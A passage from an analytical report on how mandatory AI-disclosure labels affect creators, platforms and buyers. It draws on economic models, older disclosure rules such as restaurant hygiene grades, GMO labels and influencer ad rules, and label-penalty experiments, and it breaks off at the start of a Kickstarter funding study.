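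No creator in the model can gain from the rule. People who avoid AI earn 0.2 whether or not the rule exists, since their income doesn't depend on what anyone else makes. People who use AI can only lose, because the rule adds a distrust discount and a penalty if they conceal it, and a guaranteed discount if they disclose it. So creators lose as a group in the model because it leaves out competition. An illustrator who has lost commissions to cheap AI images might well benefit from a label, but the model doesn't include this effect.

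### How much depends on the assumptions

When AI work is as good as human work, the platform's whole gain from a disclosure rule comes from audiences' dislike of the label. If every audience had an f of at least 0.5, the gain from an enforced rule would fall from 0.013 per work to about 0.007, and if none had an f above 0.5, it would rise to about 0.019. Experiments can measure how far audiences mark down labelled work, but the model also holds f fixed while AI improves, and the predicted path from strict enforcement to none depends on that assumption. If audiences grow used to AI, the rule will lose its value to the platform sooner, and if they turn against AI, the rule will stay worthwhile for longer.

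The model also assumes that all AI work is equally good. It has no careful and careless AI users for a label to help buyers distinguish, so there is no adverse selection. The model is useful for studying what happens when buyers dislike AI itself, but it can't be used to determine whether labels stop careless work from driving out good work.

Wu and colleagues also assumed that nobody suspects an AI work that the detector has missed. Amazon's customers do suspect unlabelled books, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines how they express this in reviews. Suppose audiences value every unlabelled work 10% less because it might be AI-generated. With no penalty, the share of creators who avoid AI falls from 51% to 38%, and the share who conceal it rises from 26% to 31%. This happens because the discount always applies to human-made work but applies to concealed AI work only when it escapes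 detection.

If audiences are suspicious of unlabelled work, the rule also has a benefit that the model leaves out. In the original example, 37% of unlabelled works are AI work when there is no rule. If an enforced rule removed them all and audiences stopped applying their 10% discount, a human maker's profit would rise from 0.13 to 0.20, so some creators would gain from the rule after all. But audiences would take time to notice the change, and some might never believe it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) suggests that people who think AI use is common may take a statement of "no AI use" as a dishonest denial.

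The treatment of false accusations is the least realistic part of the model. The detector is wrong equally often about human and AI work, so with β at 0.6 it wrongly flags 40% of human-made works. Wu and colleagues assumed that the creators of these works all appeal successfully at no cost. If an appeal cost 0.1 in time and lost sales, the average human maker's profit would fall from 0.2 to 0.16, and the boundary between avoiding AI and disclosing it would move from 0.64 to about 0.59.

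Without appeals, a creator who works by hand for an audience with an f of 0.3 would expect to lose about 0.04 per work under the 0.11 penalty. A platform that raised the penalty to deter concealers would also raise it for these creators. The finding that a penalty can safely end concealment therefore depends on a fair, cheap appeal or a detector that rarely accuses honest creators.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how well off buyers are. If the detector misses an AI work, the model counts the audience as getting the full value v, with no harm from the deception, even if they would have been upset to learn how the work was made. If the work were worth only fv to them, the enforced rule would raise the average value of a work from 0.82 to 0.94, rather than from 0.89 to 0.94. The original calculation suits buyers who care only about enjoyment, but this one is better for those who want to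 support human artists.

Finally, creators in the model disclose either all of their AI use or none of it, but real disclosure forms let them disclose only part. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of voluntary AI credits on social media posts, warns that someone could disclose removing a small object from a picture while hiding that a model generated all of it. The partial disclosure might even make them seem more honest. Steam and Kickstarter leave room for this because they ask developers and creators to describe their AI use in their own words. But careless answers can look similar to deliberately incomplete ones. One creator in the study, for example, ticked "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images.

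### Where other models disagree

Several economists have modelled the competition that Wu and colleagues left out. The University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026) describes a study by Tianxin Zou and two co-authors of markets where AI lets beginners produce large amounts of middling work. This work fills recommendations and makes professionals harder to find, which hurts both them and their audiences. Zou said the problem would disappear if people could clearly identify what professionals had made, and he recommended labels. Labels can help creators in these markets earn more by making them easier to find. But Zou also advised professionals to build AI into their work, and if they do, the label will no longer distinguish them from beginners.

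Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When capability hurts*, modelled two creators of unequal talent who compete on price for customers, some of whom can recognise AI work. In Wu and colleagues' model, better AI always attracts more users, but in Wang and colleagues' model it can intensify price competition so much that the weaker creator refuses to use it. When dislike of AI is strong, mandatory disclosure becomes more profitable to the platform in Wu and colleagues' model, whereas Wang and colleagues warned that it may backfire because it discourages creators from adopting AI. The disagreement is partly about whose interests count, since the platform in Wu and colleagues' model gains by discouraging AI use.

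There also seems to be a conflict over timing. Gao, Wang and Huang, in *Pandora Box or Golden Fleece*, found that a platform regulates AI fairly lightly while AI is weak, whereas Wu and colleagues recommended strict deterrence at that stage. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because in the example the penalty that counts as strict is zero or close to it while AI is poor, and grows only as AI catches up with human work.

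*AI and the research assistant* (2026) includes readers' suspicion in its model of AI disclosure in economics papers. Concealing AI use places a personal burden on an author, while disclosing it brings a stigma that co-authors divide among themselves. Readers already suspect that a paper with no disclosure used AI, so disclosing adds only the part of the stigma they hadn't assumed. If the full stigma is 10 and readers put the chance of AI use at 40%, disclosing adds 6 for a sole author but only 2 for each member of a team of three. Larger teams should therefore be more willing to disclose.

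In the raw data, solo authors disclosed more often than teams of any size. This doesn't fit the theory well, although the data can't show how many of the papers without a disclosure used AI. The useful result for storefronts is that the more buyers already suspect AI in unlabelled work, the less an honest creator loses by disclosing it.

Another approach is to put the burden of proof on people who don't use AI. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argued that buyers will pay extra for some kinds of work if they can verify that a person made it. A "human-made" label could offer that assurance, but only while faking it costs more than the premium buyers will pay. If the premium grows, so does the incentive to cheat, and a reliable label can become unreliable even if the way it is issued doesn't change.

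Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, uses no labels or detectors. In this model, AI work is no worse than human work, but there is too much of some kinds and too little of others because creators who use AI accept whatever it tends to produce. A work earns less as its kind becomes more crowded. In one version of the formula, if there are four times as many works of a kind as its audience justifies, each earns half of what it would if the number matched the audience.

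The platform responds by sharing some of its revenue with creators according to what kind of work they made, regardless of how they made it, so nobody has a reason to lie about using AI. Chaimanowong showed that this can bring back valuable human work and still raise the platform's profit. However, the scheme addresses variety, not careless workmanship. The model also limits each creator to one work, so it leaves out people who upload dozens of AI projects and could collect the payment on every one.

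## What mandatory disclosure did in other markets

Economists who model AI labels reach different conclusions partly because they assume different reactions from buyers and sellers. Researchers have measured such reactions in older markets where governments required sellers to disclose information. Los Angeles graded restaurants on hygiene, which customers couldn't judge. Vermont made food companies tell shoppers how they made their products, and Germany made influencers disclose payments that outsiders can rarely see. Each case resembles AI labelling in one respect. Laboratory experiments help explain how buyers interpret a label or its absence.

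### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade card after every health inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while cards for lower scores showed the number. Cities within the county could decide whether restaurants had to display the card, so during 1998 display was mandatory in some places and optional in others.

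In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Where display was compulsory, scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

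But a restaurant's score could rise because its kitchen was cleaner or because its inspector was more lenient. After the cards were introduced, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. Their main evidence that kitchens had really become cleaner was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

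In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about adopting restaurant grades and found that 61% of them cited that result. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, they saw that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Illness was already falling as the outbreak ended, and Northern California had largely escaped it, so the rest of the state was a poor comparison. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, introduced no grades, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect.

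In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) considered this unlikely. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and the original method detected the drop across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had time to grade most of the county's 20,000 restaurants. The outbreak seemed to come mainly from one large egg ranch, and egg producers had since adopted stricter safety measures. When Handan-Nader and Ho added just two earlier years of data, they found no evidence that the grades had reduced hospital admissions.

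Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it is still reasonable to believe that customers rewarded good grades and that restaurants tried to get them. Without the health result, though, it is much harder to tell how much the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. The effect on quality is therefore uncertain, even though scholars often treated this case as a model of successful disclosure.

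### Labels on genetically engineered food

Labels on genetically engineered food are a closer comparison to AI labels than hygiene grades are, because they describe how a product was made rather than the result. In July 2016, Vermont became the only US state to enforce compulsory labels of this kind. A federal law overrode the state's rule later that month, but labelled packages stayed on the shelves for many months.

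Opposition to genetically engineered food fell in Vermont after mandatory labels appeared, although critics had worried that shoppers would read the label as a safety warning. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) uses difference-in-differences to compare Vermont with the rest of the country, based on 7,871 survey responses from before and after the labels appeared. On a five-point scale, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose slightly elsewhere, a relative fall of 0.28.

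The headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from an analysis that allows for separate trends in Vermont and elsewhere. The simpler comparison gives a fall of about 8%. The two surveys also used different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed the use of genetically modified organisms in food, while people elsewhere said how worried they were that such food was a health hazard. The comparison holds only if answers to both questions would have moved in parallel without the labels.

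The timing also makes it unclear whether the labels reduced opposition. Opposition in Vermont averaged 3.74 in March 2014 and rose to 4.01 in March 2016, shortly before the labels appeared. It dropped to 3.47 that November but was back at 3.72 by March 2017. The labels may have reassured people by giving them a sense of control, as Kolodinsky and Lusk suggested, or the approaching law may have temporarily alarmed them. Neither explanation suggests that the labels caused a lasting backlash.

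Purchase data support the same conclusion. In *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023) found that Vermont's compulsory label had no effect on demand. However, the political debate increased sales of products labelled "non-GMO" before the law took effect, including in states that considered a similar law but never introduced it. Adalja and colleagues concluded that these voluntary labels may have made the compulsory one unnecessary. That finding is hard to apply to creative work, because independent organisations certified the non-GMO labels, whereas a "no AI" claim usually relies on the creator's word.

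Food manufacturers reacted more strongly than shoppers. Almost all beet sugar in the United States comes from genetically engineered plants and cane sugar does not, but buyers had treated them as the same product. According to Carter and Schaefer (2019), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, manufacturers switched from beet to cane sugar because they worried about the label, which lowered the price of beet sugar by about 13% and raised that of cane sugar by about 1%. A game studio might similarly give up AI-generated portraits because it fears the label, even if most players would ignore it. That would change how the studio makes its games but might not make them better.

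### Paid posts by influencers

Advertising labels on social media depend on self-declaration, as AI labels do, because a follower who sees an influencer praise a face cream can't tell whether the brand paid for the post. A food manufacturer, by contrast, can find out which crop its sugar came from.

In October 2016, Germany's media authorities made clear that advertising disclosure rules applied to social media, and legal cases and fines soon followed. Spain had no comparable rules. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) compares Instagram influencers in the two countries before and after the change. German influencers labelled many more of their posts as advertising, but they also posted 12% more sponsored content, and undisclosed advertising made up a larger share of what people saw. Likes and comments fell, which suggests followers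 were worse off.

In a 2021 draft, Ershov and Mitchell explain how labels can encourage hidden advertising. Suppose 30 of an influencer's 100 posts are advertisements and none has a label. Followers will suspect every post, because each has a 30% chance of being an advertisement. If the influencer then labels 20 of the advertisements, only 10 of the remaining 80 posts are advertisements, or 12.5%. Followers can now trust unlabelled posts more, so hidden advertisements do better. The Instagram data fit this explanation, because undisclosed advertisements gained likes relative to ordinary posts.

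On a storefront, honest declarations could likewise make unlabelled works more attractive and so reward creators who conceal their AI use. The effect on supply would probably depend on how quickly sellers can produce more work. An influencer can add another paid post in minutes, and someone who sells AI-generated images can upload more almost as quickly, but a studio can't quickly make another large game when concealment becomes more profitable.

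Ershov and Mitchell could not observe payments, so they identified hidden advertising from the wording of posts. They used keywords such as "promo code" and software trained on declared advertisements from Germany after the rules changed. If German influencers began to write differently for some other reason, the software might have counted the change as more advertising. Under several versions of the method, sponsored posts rose as a share of all posts, by 3 to 7 percentage points in the draft.

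In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) studied over 100 million Twitter posts that mentioned any of 268 brands between 2014 and 2021. They estimated that 96% of the sponsored posts carried no disclosure, or 82% using a deliberately cautious version of their method. Both estimates assume that undisclosed advertisements use much the same language as disclosed ones, which they could not test directly.

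Influencers risked little by breaking the US rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces them, learned about violations mainly from complaints and had never fined an influencer. The only brand it had fined was Teami, a tea and skincare company, which paid $1 million. The undisclosed share of advertising fell only slightly over the eight years, although the commission's guidance became stricter. In Germany, where authorities did impose fines, earlier research cited by Ershov and colleagues found that 40% to 60% of advertising on Instagram was still undisclosed. The US and German figures come from different platforms and methods, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference between them.

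### How buyers read silence and partial information

Los Angeles also offers a test of unravelling, the theory that sellers have to reveal their quality because buyers distrust those who don't. In cities where restaurants could choose whether to display their cards, hygiene scores still rose by 3.9%, though Jin and Leslie warned that owners may have been preparing for compulsory display. The revenue figures fit the theory less well. Revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suspected that customers who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't come yet, so a restaurant with a B could hide its card and be mistaken for one with an A.

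Sellers with good news may stay silent too. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary grading system for restaurants, concluded that the better A-grade restaurants used silence as a sign of confidence, while weaker A-grade and stronger B-grade restaurants displayed their grades to stand out. In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people often withheld bad news and that the other players were not sceptical enough about the silence.

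A compulsory label can make buyers trust unlabelled products more. In a choice experiment with over 1,300 people, Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, found that labels identifying genetically modified produce increased demand for unlabelled produce. They suggested that, under a compulsory rule, shoppers may stop distinguishing between unlabelled food and food labelled "not GM". If Steam's customers reason the same way, a game with no AI notice benefits from an implied "no AI" claim that its developer never had to make or defend.

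Even a truthful label can stop being useful when bad products take over a market. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 people could delegate decisions to any of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the poor ones, because their scores did not reflect problems in their data.

When six of the ten systems were poor, a system chosen at random would be right 45% of the time. Choosing only among those with high scores raised this to 65%, above the 55% that Erlei and colleagues expected of people deciding alone. When nine were poor, three of the four high-scoring systems were poor, so a participant who relied on the score would be right only about 34% of the time.

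Participants who saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data could identify the good system with certainty, but they still delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they could have. Some buyers may similarly avoid good AI-generated work even when they have reliable evidence of its quality.

### Where an AI label falls

Three features help explain why these labels had such different effects: whether a label reports an outcome or a process, whether an inspector or the seller decides its content, and how easily others can spot a missing or false one.

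| Label | What it reports | Who decides what it says | How easily others can spot a missing or false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles hygiene grade | Outcome: cleanliness at inspection | County inspector | Easily, where display is compulsory |
| Accuracy score in the AI experiment | Outcome: part of each system's quality | Experimenters | No false scores to spot |
| Vermont food label | Process: genetic engineering | Food manufacturer | With some work, by tracing ingredients |
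| Influencer's advertising label | Process: payment behind the post | Influencer | With difficulty |
| Storefront's AI label | Process: use of generative AI | Creator | With difficulty |

A storefront's AI label is most like an influencer's advertising label, so the influencer studies are a better guide to its likely effects than the hygiene grades. They suggest that a disclosure rule will produce many honest declarations but also a good deal of concealment.

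Because restaurant grades measure outcomes and AI labels disclose process, sellers also have different ways to respond to them. A restaurant with a B can repair its fridge and earn an A, but a developer who spends another year improving a game made with AI will still have to label it. Developers can avoid the label only by not using AI or by hiding that they used it, so the rule doesn't directly reward better work.

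Storefronts that review works before release, as Valve does, have more power over creators than the Federal Trade Commission had over influencers. But they have no test for AI use as simple as measuring the temperature of food, which Los Angeles restaurant inspectors could do.

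## Experiments on how audiences judge works labelled as AI

The more an AI label lowers audiences' opinion of a work, the more reason creators have to conceal their AI use. Researchers measure this effect by showing people the same work under different labels. They assign the labels at random, so any difference in ratings beyond chance should come from the label.

Comparing AI works with human works can't isolate the penalty for an AI label, because the works themselves also differ. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment with 817 US adults varied the pictures and the labels separately. Participants rated AI-generated headshots higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosing that AI had made a picture lowered its rating.

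*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed a poetry experiment that had found a similar pattern. Readers who saw no author's name rated AI-written poems 5.30 out of 7 on average, and poems by Shakespeare, Dickinson and three other poets 4.18. Other readers saw the same poems with labels. Those who believed an AI program had written the poems rated them 0.81 points lower than those who believed named poets had. The label therefore affected ratings less than the difference between the poems, which favoured AI by 1.12 points. Some of the 0.81 points may reflect the poets' fame.

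### How large the penalty is

The largest set of experiments is in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024 and registered their plans in advance. Participants read a poem or short story, usually written by ChatGPT, and were told that either AI or a person had written it. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% compared with the human label.

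Raj and colleagues tried to reduce the penalty by changing the narrator's perspective, replacing human characters with animals or robots, and telling participants about AI's abilities, but none of these worked reliably. In one experiment, giving the AI a name and a personality made the penalty worse, though two further experiments did not reproduce this.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no statistically significant difference in how people rated AI-written stories credited to a human, to an AI or to nobody. They showed each of 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to the AI model Claude, or to nobody. The average score for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend was 4.72 under the human label, 4.52 under the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

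But the AI-labelled stories scored about 4% lower than the human-labelled ones, close to the average fall that Raj and colleagues found, and 254 participants are too few to distinguish such a small effect from chance. The two studies are therefore compatible. Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories than the human-labelled ones, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference.

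Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured choices instead of ratings. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Each of 556 people compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched a style such as "Cockney" or "Dream".

Without labels, participants chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels. The researchers measured bias as the difference between correct and swapped labels, which was 13.7 percentage points. The human label named Queneau, so his reputation may have contributed to this difference. Haverals and Martin also tested the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on AI judges.

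The 13 AI models used as judges showed a much larger bias. Under the original labels, they chose the AI passage 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped. A storefront that used such a model to rank or recommend works could penalise labelled ones more heavily than its customers would. It could avoid this by removing the label before passing the work to the model.

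In a visual art experiment described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 565 people also gave identical paintings lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label called them AI-generated rather than human-created. Results for music are mixed. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) summarises earlier studies that found no systematic bias against AI-composed pop, but did find lower ratings for classical excerpts credited to AI and bias among people who play Irish folk music. Tradition and authenticity may matter more to some audiences than to others, so a storefront can't assume that the average result for short stories applies to its own customers.

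### Whether buyers pay less

Giving a low rating or stating a preference for human-made work costs people nothing. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but experiments with real money have not found that people do.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and half knew it came from ChatGPT. At the midpoint, each reader said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers then drew a price at random, and readers who had offered at least that much got the ending at that price. Readers had no reason to understate their offer, because it didn't affect the price they paid.

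The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But it changed the average offer by only 0.2 cents (1.1%) and the amount of typing by 1.7%, and it reduced reading time by about 2%. None of these three differences was statistically significant. Readers were somewhat less likely to remember a detail from the story when it carried the AI label.

The AI label could still reduce offers slightly. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a rating fall of 0.28 standard deviations would predict offers about 1.3 cents lower, on an average of roughly 18 cents. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a difference. That explanation fits less well for the 37% or so of participants who said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference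 to offers.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the same question with computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals each improved basic games, such as a version of Tetris, by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent, with no human involved. Other participants then tried the games and said how much they would pay, up to $1, to play one for at least a minute instead of the basic version.

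In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs' games. The professionals' games also earned less than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents when they did, which is not a significant difference. Buyers who saw no label couldn't tell the AI's games from the human designers' games, so the labels gave buyers new information. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

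This experiment compared AI-assisted games with AI-generated ones and included none made without AI, so it can't show how much buyers would pay to avoid AI altogether. The reported figures also imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the experiment could have missed a 6% fall in the price of a 47-cent game, which is about 3 cents.

In their model of disclosure, Wu and colleagues assume that audiences' acceptance of AI is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If every audience instead valued labelled work at 94% of its unlabelled value, in line with the average fall in story ratings, all the creators in the worked example would use AI and disclose it. They would earn about 0.41 per work, compared with 0.35 from concealing AI use and 0.20 from avoiding AI. Widespread concealment would then need another explanation, such as creators overestimating how much a label lowers a work's value,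 or selling to the minority of buyers who refuse AI work.

### Whether AI-assisted work is marked down less

Some disclosure rules treat AI assistance more leniently than AI generation, and Amazon doesn't ask authors to declare AI assistance at all. Readers in two experiments by Raj and colleagues were not significantly more lenient towards assistance. In their last experiment, the researchers showed 1,572 people one of five prize-winning short stories, all written by humans, and said it was written by a person, by an AI model, or by a person using an AI model. Both labels that mentioned AI lowered the story's appeal by 0.39 points. An earlier experiment with 665 people also found no significant difference between those two labels.

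People may assume that any mention of AI means full automation. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, cites earlier research that found this for news headlines. The label on the prize-winning stories also left readers to guess whether the writer had used AI to check spelling or to invent the plot. Steam and Kickstarter ask creators to explain their use of AI, which could make the difference clear, but these experiments used only short labels, so they can't show whether an explanation would reduce the penalty.

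Expecting a label can also change how people work. In the two experiments reported in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, participants made images with an AI tool. When they expected the audience to learn that they had used AI, most left the creative work to the tool because they feared that viewers wouldn't recognise their contribution. Audiences noticed less human creativity in these images, with or without a label.

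A disclosure rule could make careful AI users careless, which would threaten quality more directly than a small fall in ratings. The risk is probably greatest for people making quick images with little at stake. A studio that depends on a game's reviews has a strong reason to keep improving the game even if the store page mentions AI.

### Why labels lower ratings

One explanation is that people value effort and assume AI work takes little. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes under the AI label. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. Video game players seem to reason similarly, since *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) found that Steam reviewers saw generative AI as a sign that the developer had invested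 little.

But if effort mattered greatly, a fall from 148 minutes to 6 should have lowered ratings more than it did. Readers may instead have enjoyed a story first and then assumed it had taken a long time to write.

Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation. In every experiment where they measured it, people found AI-labelled writing less authentic, and the penalty was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for perceived authenticity. However, participants judged authenticity after seeing the label, so a general dislike of AI could have lowered both scores.

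Another possibility is that people regard AI use as illegitimate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved. The experiments measured trust, which may not change along with people's enjoyment of a game or song.

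People may also object to AI on moral grounds. Among Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods and about a third had ethical or environmental concerns. But 81% said human writing was more meaningful. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* likewise argues that worries about copying, lost jobs and copyright don't explain all reactions to AI art.

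Most of these studies changed only the label and asked people what they thought of the work, so they can't distinguish between the explanations. A better test would keep the label and the work the same and change participants' beliefs one at a time, as in the table.

| Explanation | What to tell half of the participants | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The maker spent months revising the work | The penalty shrinks when people believe the work was hard |
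| Authenticity | The work describes something that happened to its maker | The penalty shrinks when people see a real person behind the work |
| Legitimacy | Professionals in this field accept this use of AI | The penalty shrinks when AI use seems normal |
| Moral objection | The artists whose work trained the model agreed and received payment | The penalty shrinks when nobody seems to have been wronged |

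Researchers would need to give the same information about human-labelled work where possible, because describing months of revision might raise ratings for both kinds of work equally and leave the penalty for the AI label unchanged. Knowing what causes the penalty would also help storefronts design their disclosure forms. If the main cause is a perceived lack of effort, creators could reduce the penalty by describing what they did themselves. If the objection is moral, buyers would need to know which model the creator used and how its developer obtained the training data.

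### What people assume about unlabelled works

Labels on some works can change how people see the rest. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events in the pictures had happened. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels reduced belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in unlabelled images by about a fifth of that amount. In two survey experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled images seem more authentic.

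Both studies used mostly political posts, in which a fake picture can mislead people about events in a way that a fantasy portrait can't. The results suggest that some buyers would take a missing AI label as a sign that a human made the work, which would help creators who conceal their AI use. But the effect on images was small, and the results don't show that buyers would think an unlabelled game was better.

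If people already assume that a person made a work, a label saying so may add little. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, showed short videos to 618 people. The AI label lowered their estimate of the creator's effort, but a "human-made" label had no significant effect compared with no label. The "No AI" tag on itch.io may therefore do little to raise the value of human work, although it helps buyers who search for it. By contrast, *Struggle Premium* cites research concluding that people raise their valuation of human-made art rather than lower their valuation of AI art.

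Chen and colleagues examined what people believe when pictures have no labels, using a public online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The median participant got 60% right. Participants thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites.

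Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it. Buyers who want to avoid AI therefore can't rely on their taste to identify it, which strengthens the case for labels that show them which works are AI-made.

The data don't show whether people like a picture more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. Chen and colleagues suggested an experiment in which researchers remind some participants of an unrelated reason for their good mood. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human artist, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and believing a human made it.

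Suspicion of AI use can also harm creators who used none. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter was almost the same with either image. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph. Some of them may have already distrusted the outlet, so the belief may not have caused all of the difference. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the pictures.

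### How a store page differs from an experiment

Participants in these experiments usually saw a few hundred words, a picture or a minute of gameplay just once. Someone who spends 40 hours on a game has much more to judge it by, so the label may come to matter less. Buyers on a storefront can also see prices and other customers' reviews, which might outweigh a notice about AI.

Buyers may not notice the label either. Todasco and Cesare placed the author's name directly above a very short story, and 14% of participants still couldn't identify the label they had seen. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers remembered who had designed a game, but the researchers had made this information prominent. A notice on a store page competes for attention with trailers, screenshots and discounts. For these reasons, the penalty among people who have already bought a work may be smaller than the experiments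 suggest.

An AI label could have a larger effect on the decision to try a work. Abel and Johnson asked people for offers after they had read half the story, and cautioned that the results may not apply to the decision to start reading. On a storefront, buyers can see the label before they try the work, and itch.io's filter can remove labelled works from their search results. Even if most people rate labelled work only slightly lower, its creator could lose many sales because some buyers never try it.

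## Before-and-after studies of Kickstarter and image marketplaces

Participants in experiments rarely spend their own money or choose from a full storefront. Studies of real marketplaces avoid these problems, but other things are usually changing when a new rule takes effect. Difference-in-differences, the method used in the Vermont food-label study, is meant to separate the rule's effect from those other changes.

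Suppose a crowdfunding site introduces an AI disclosure rule, and the average AI project then raises $7,000 instead of $10,000, a fall of 30%. Backers may have been spending less on everything. If projects without AI fell from $8,000 to $7,200, or 10%, AI projects would have raised about $9,000 if they had also fallen 10%. They raised 22% less than that, and the method attributes this 22% to the rule. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, but not of something that affects only AI projects, such as a scandal about AI art.

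### The fall in funding on Kickstarter

In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) applied this method to 35,832 Kickstarter projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, about a year either side of the site's AI disclosure rule. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of about 130 keywords, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", and compared these projects with all the others. They adjusted for differences such as funding goal, category and the creator's earlier successes.

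After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than expected from the comparison group's trend. Their chance of reaching the funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points, and Kickstarter creators who miss their goal receive nothing. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which supports the comparison.

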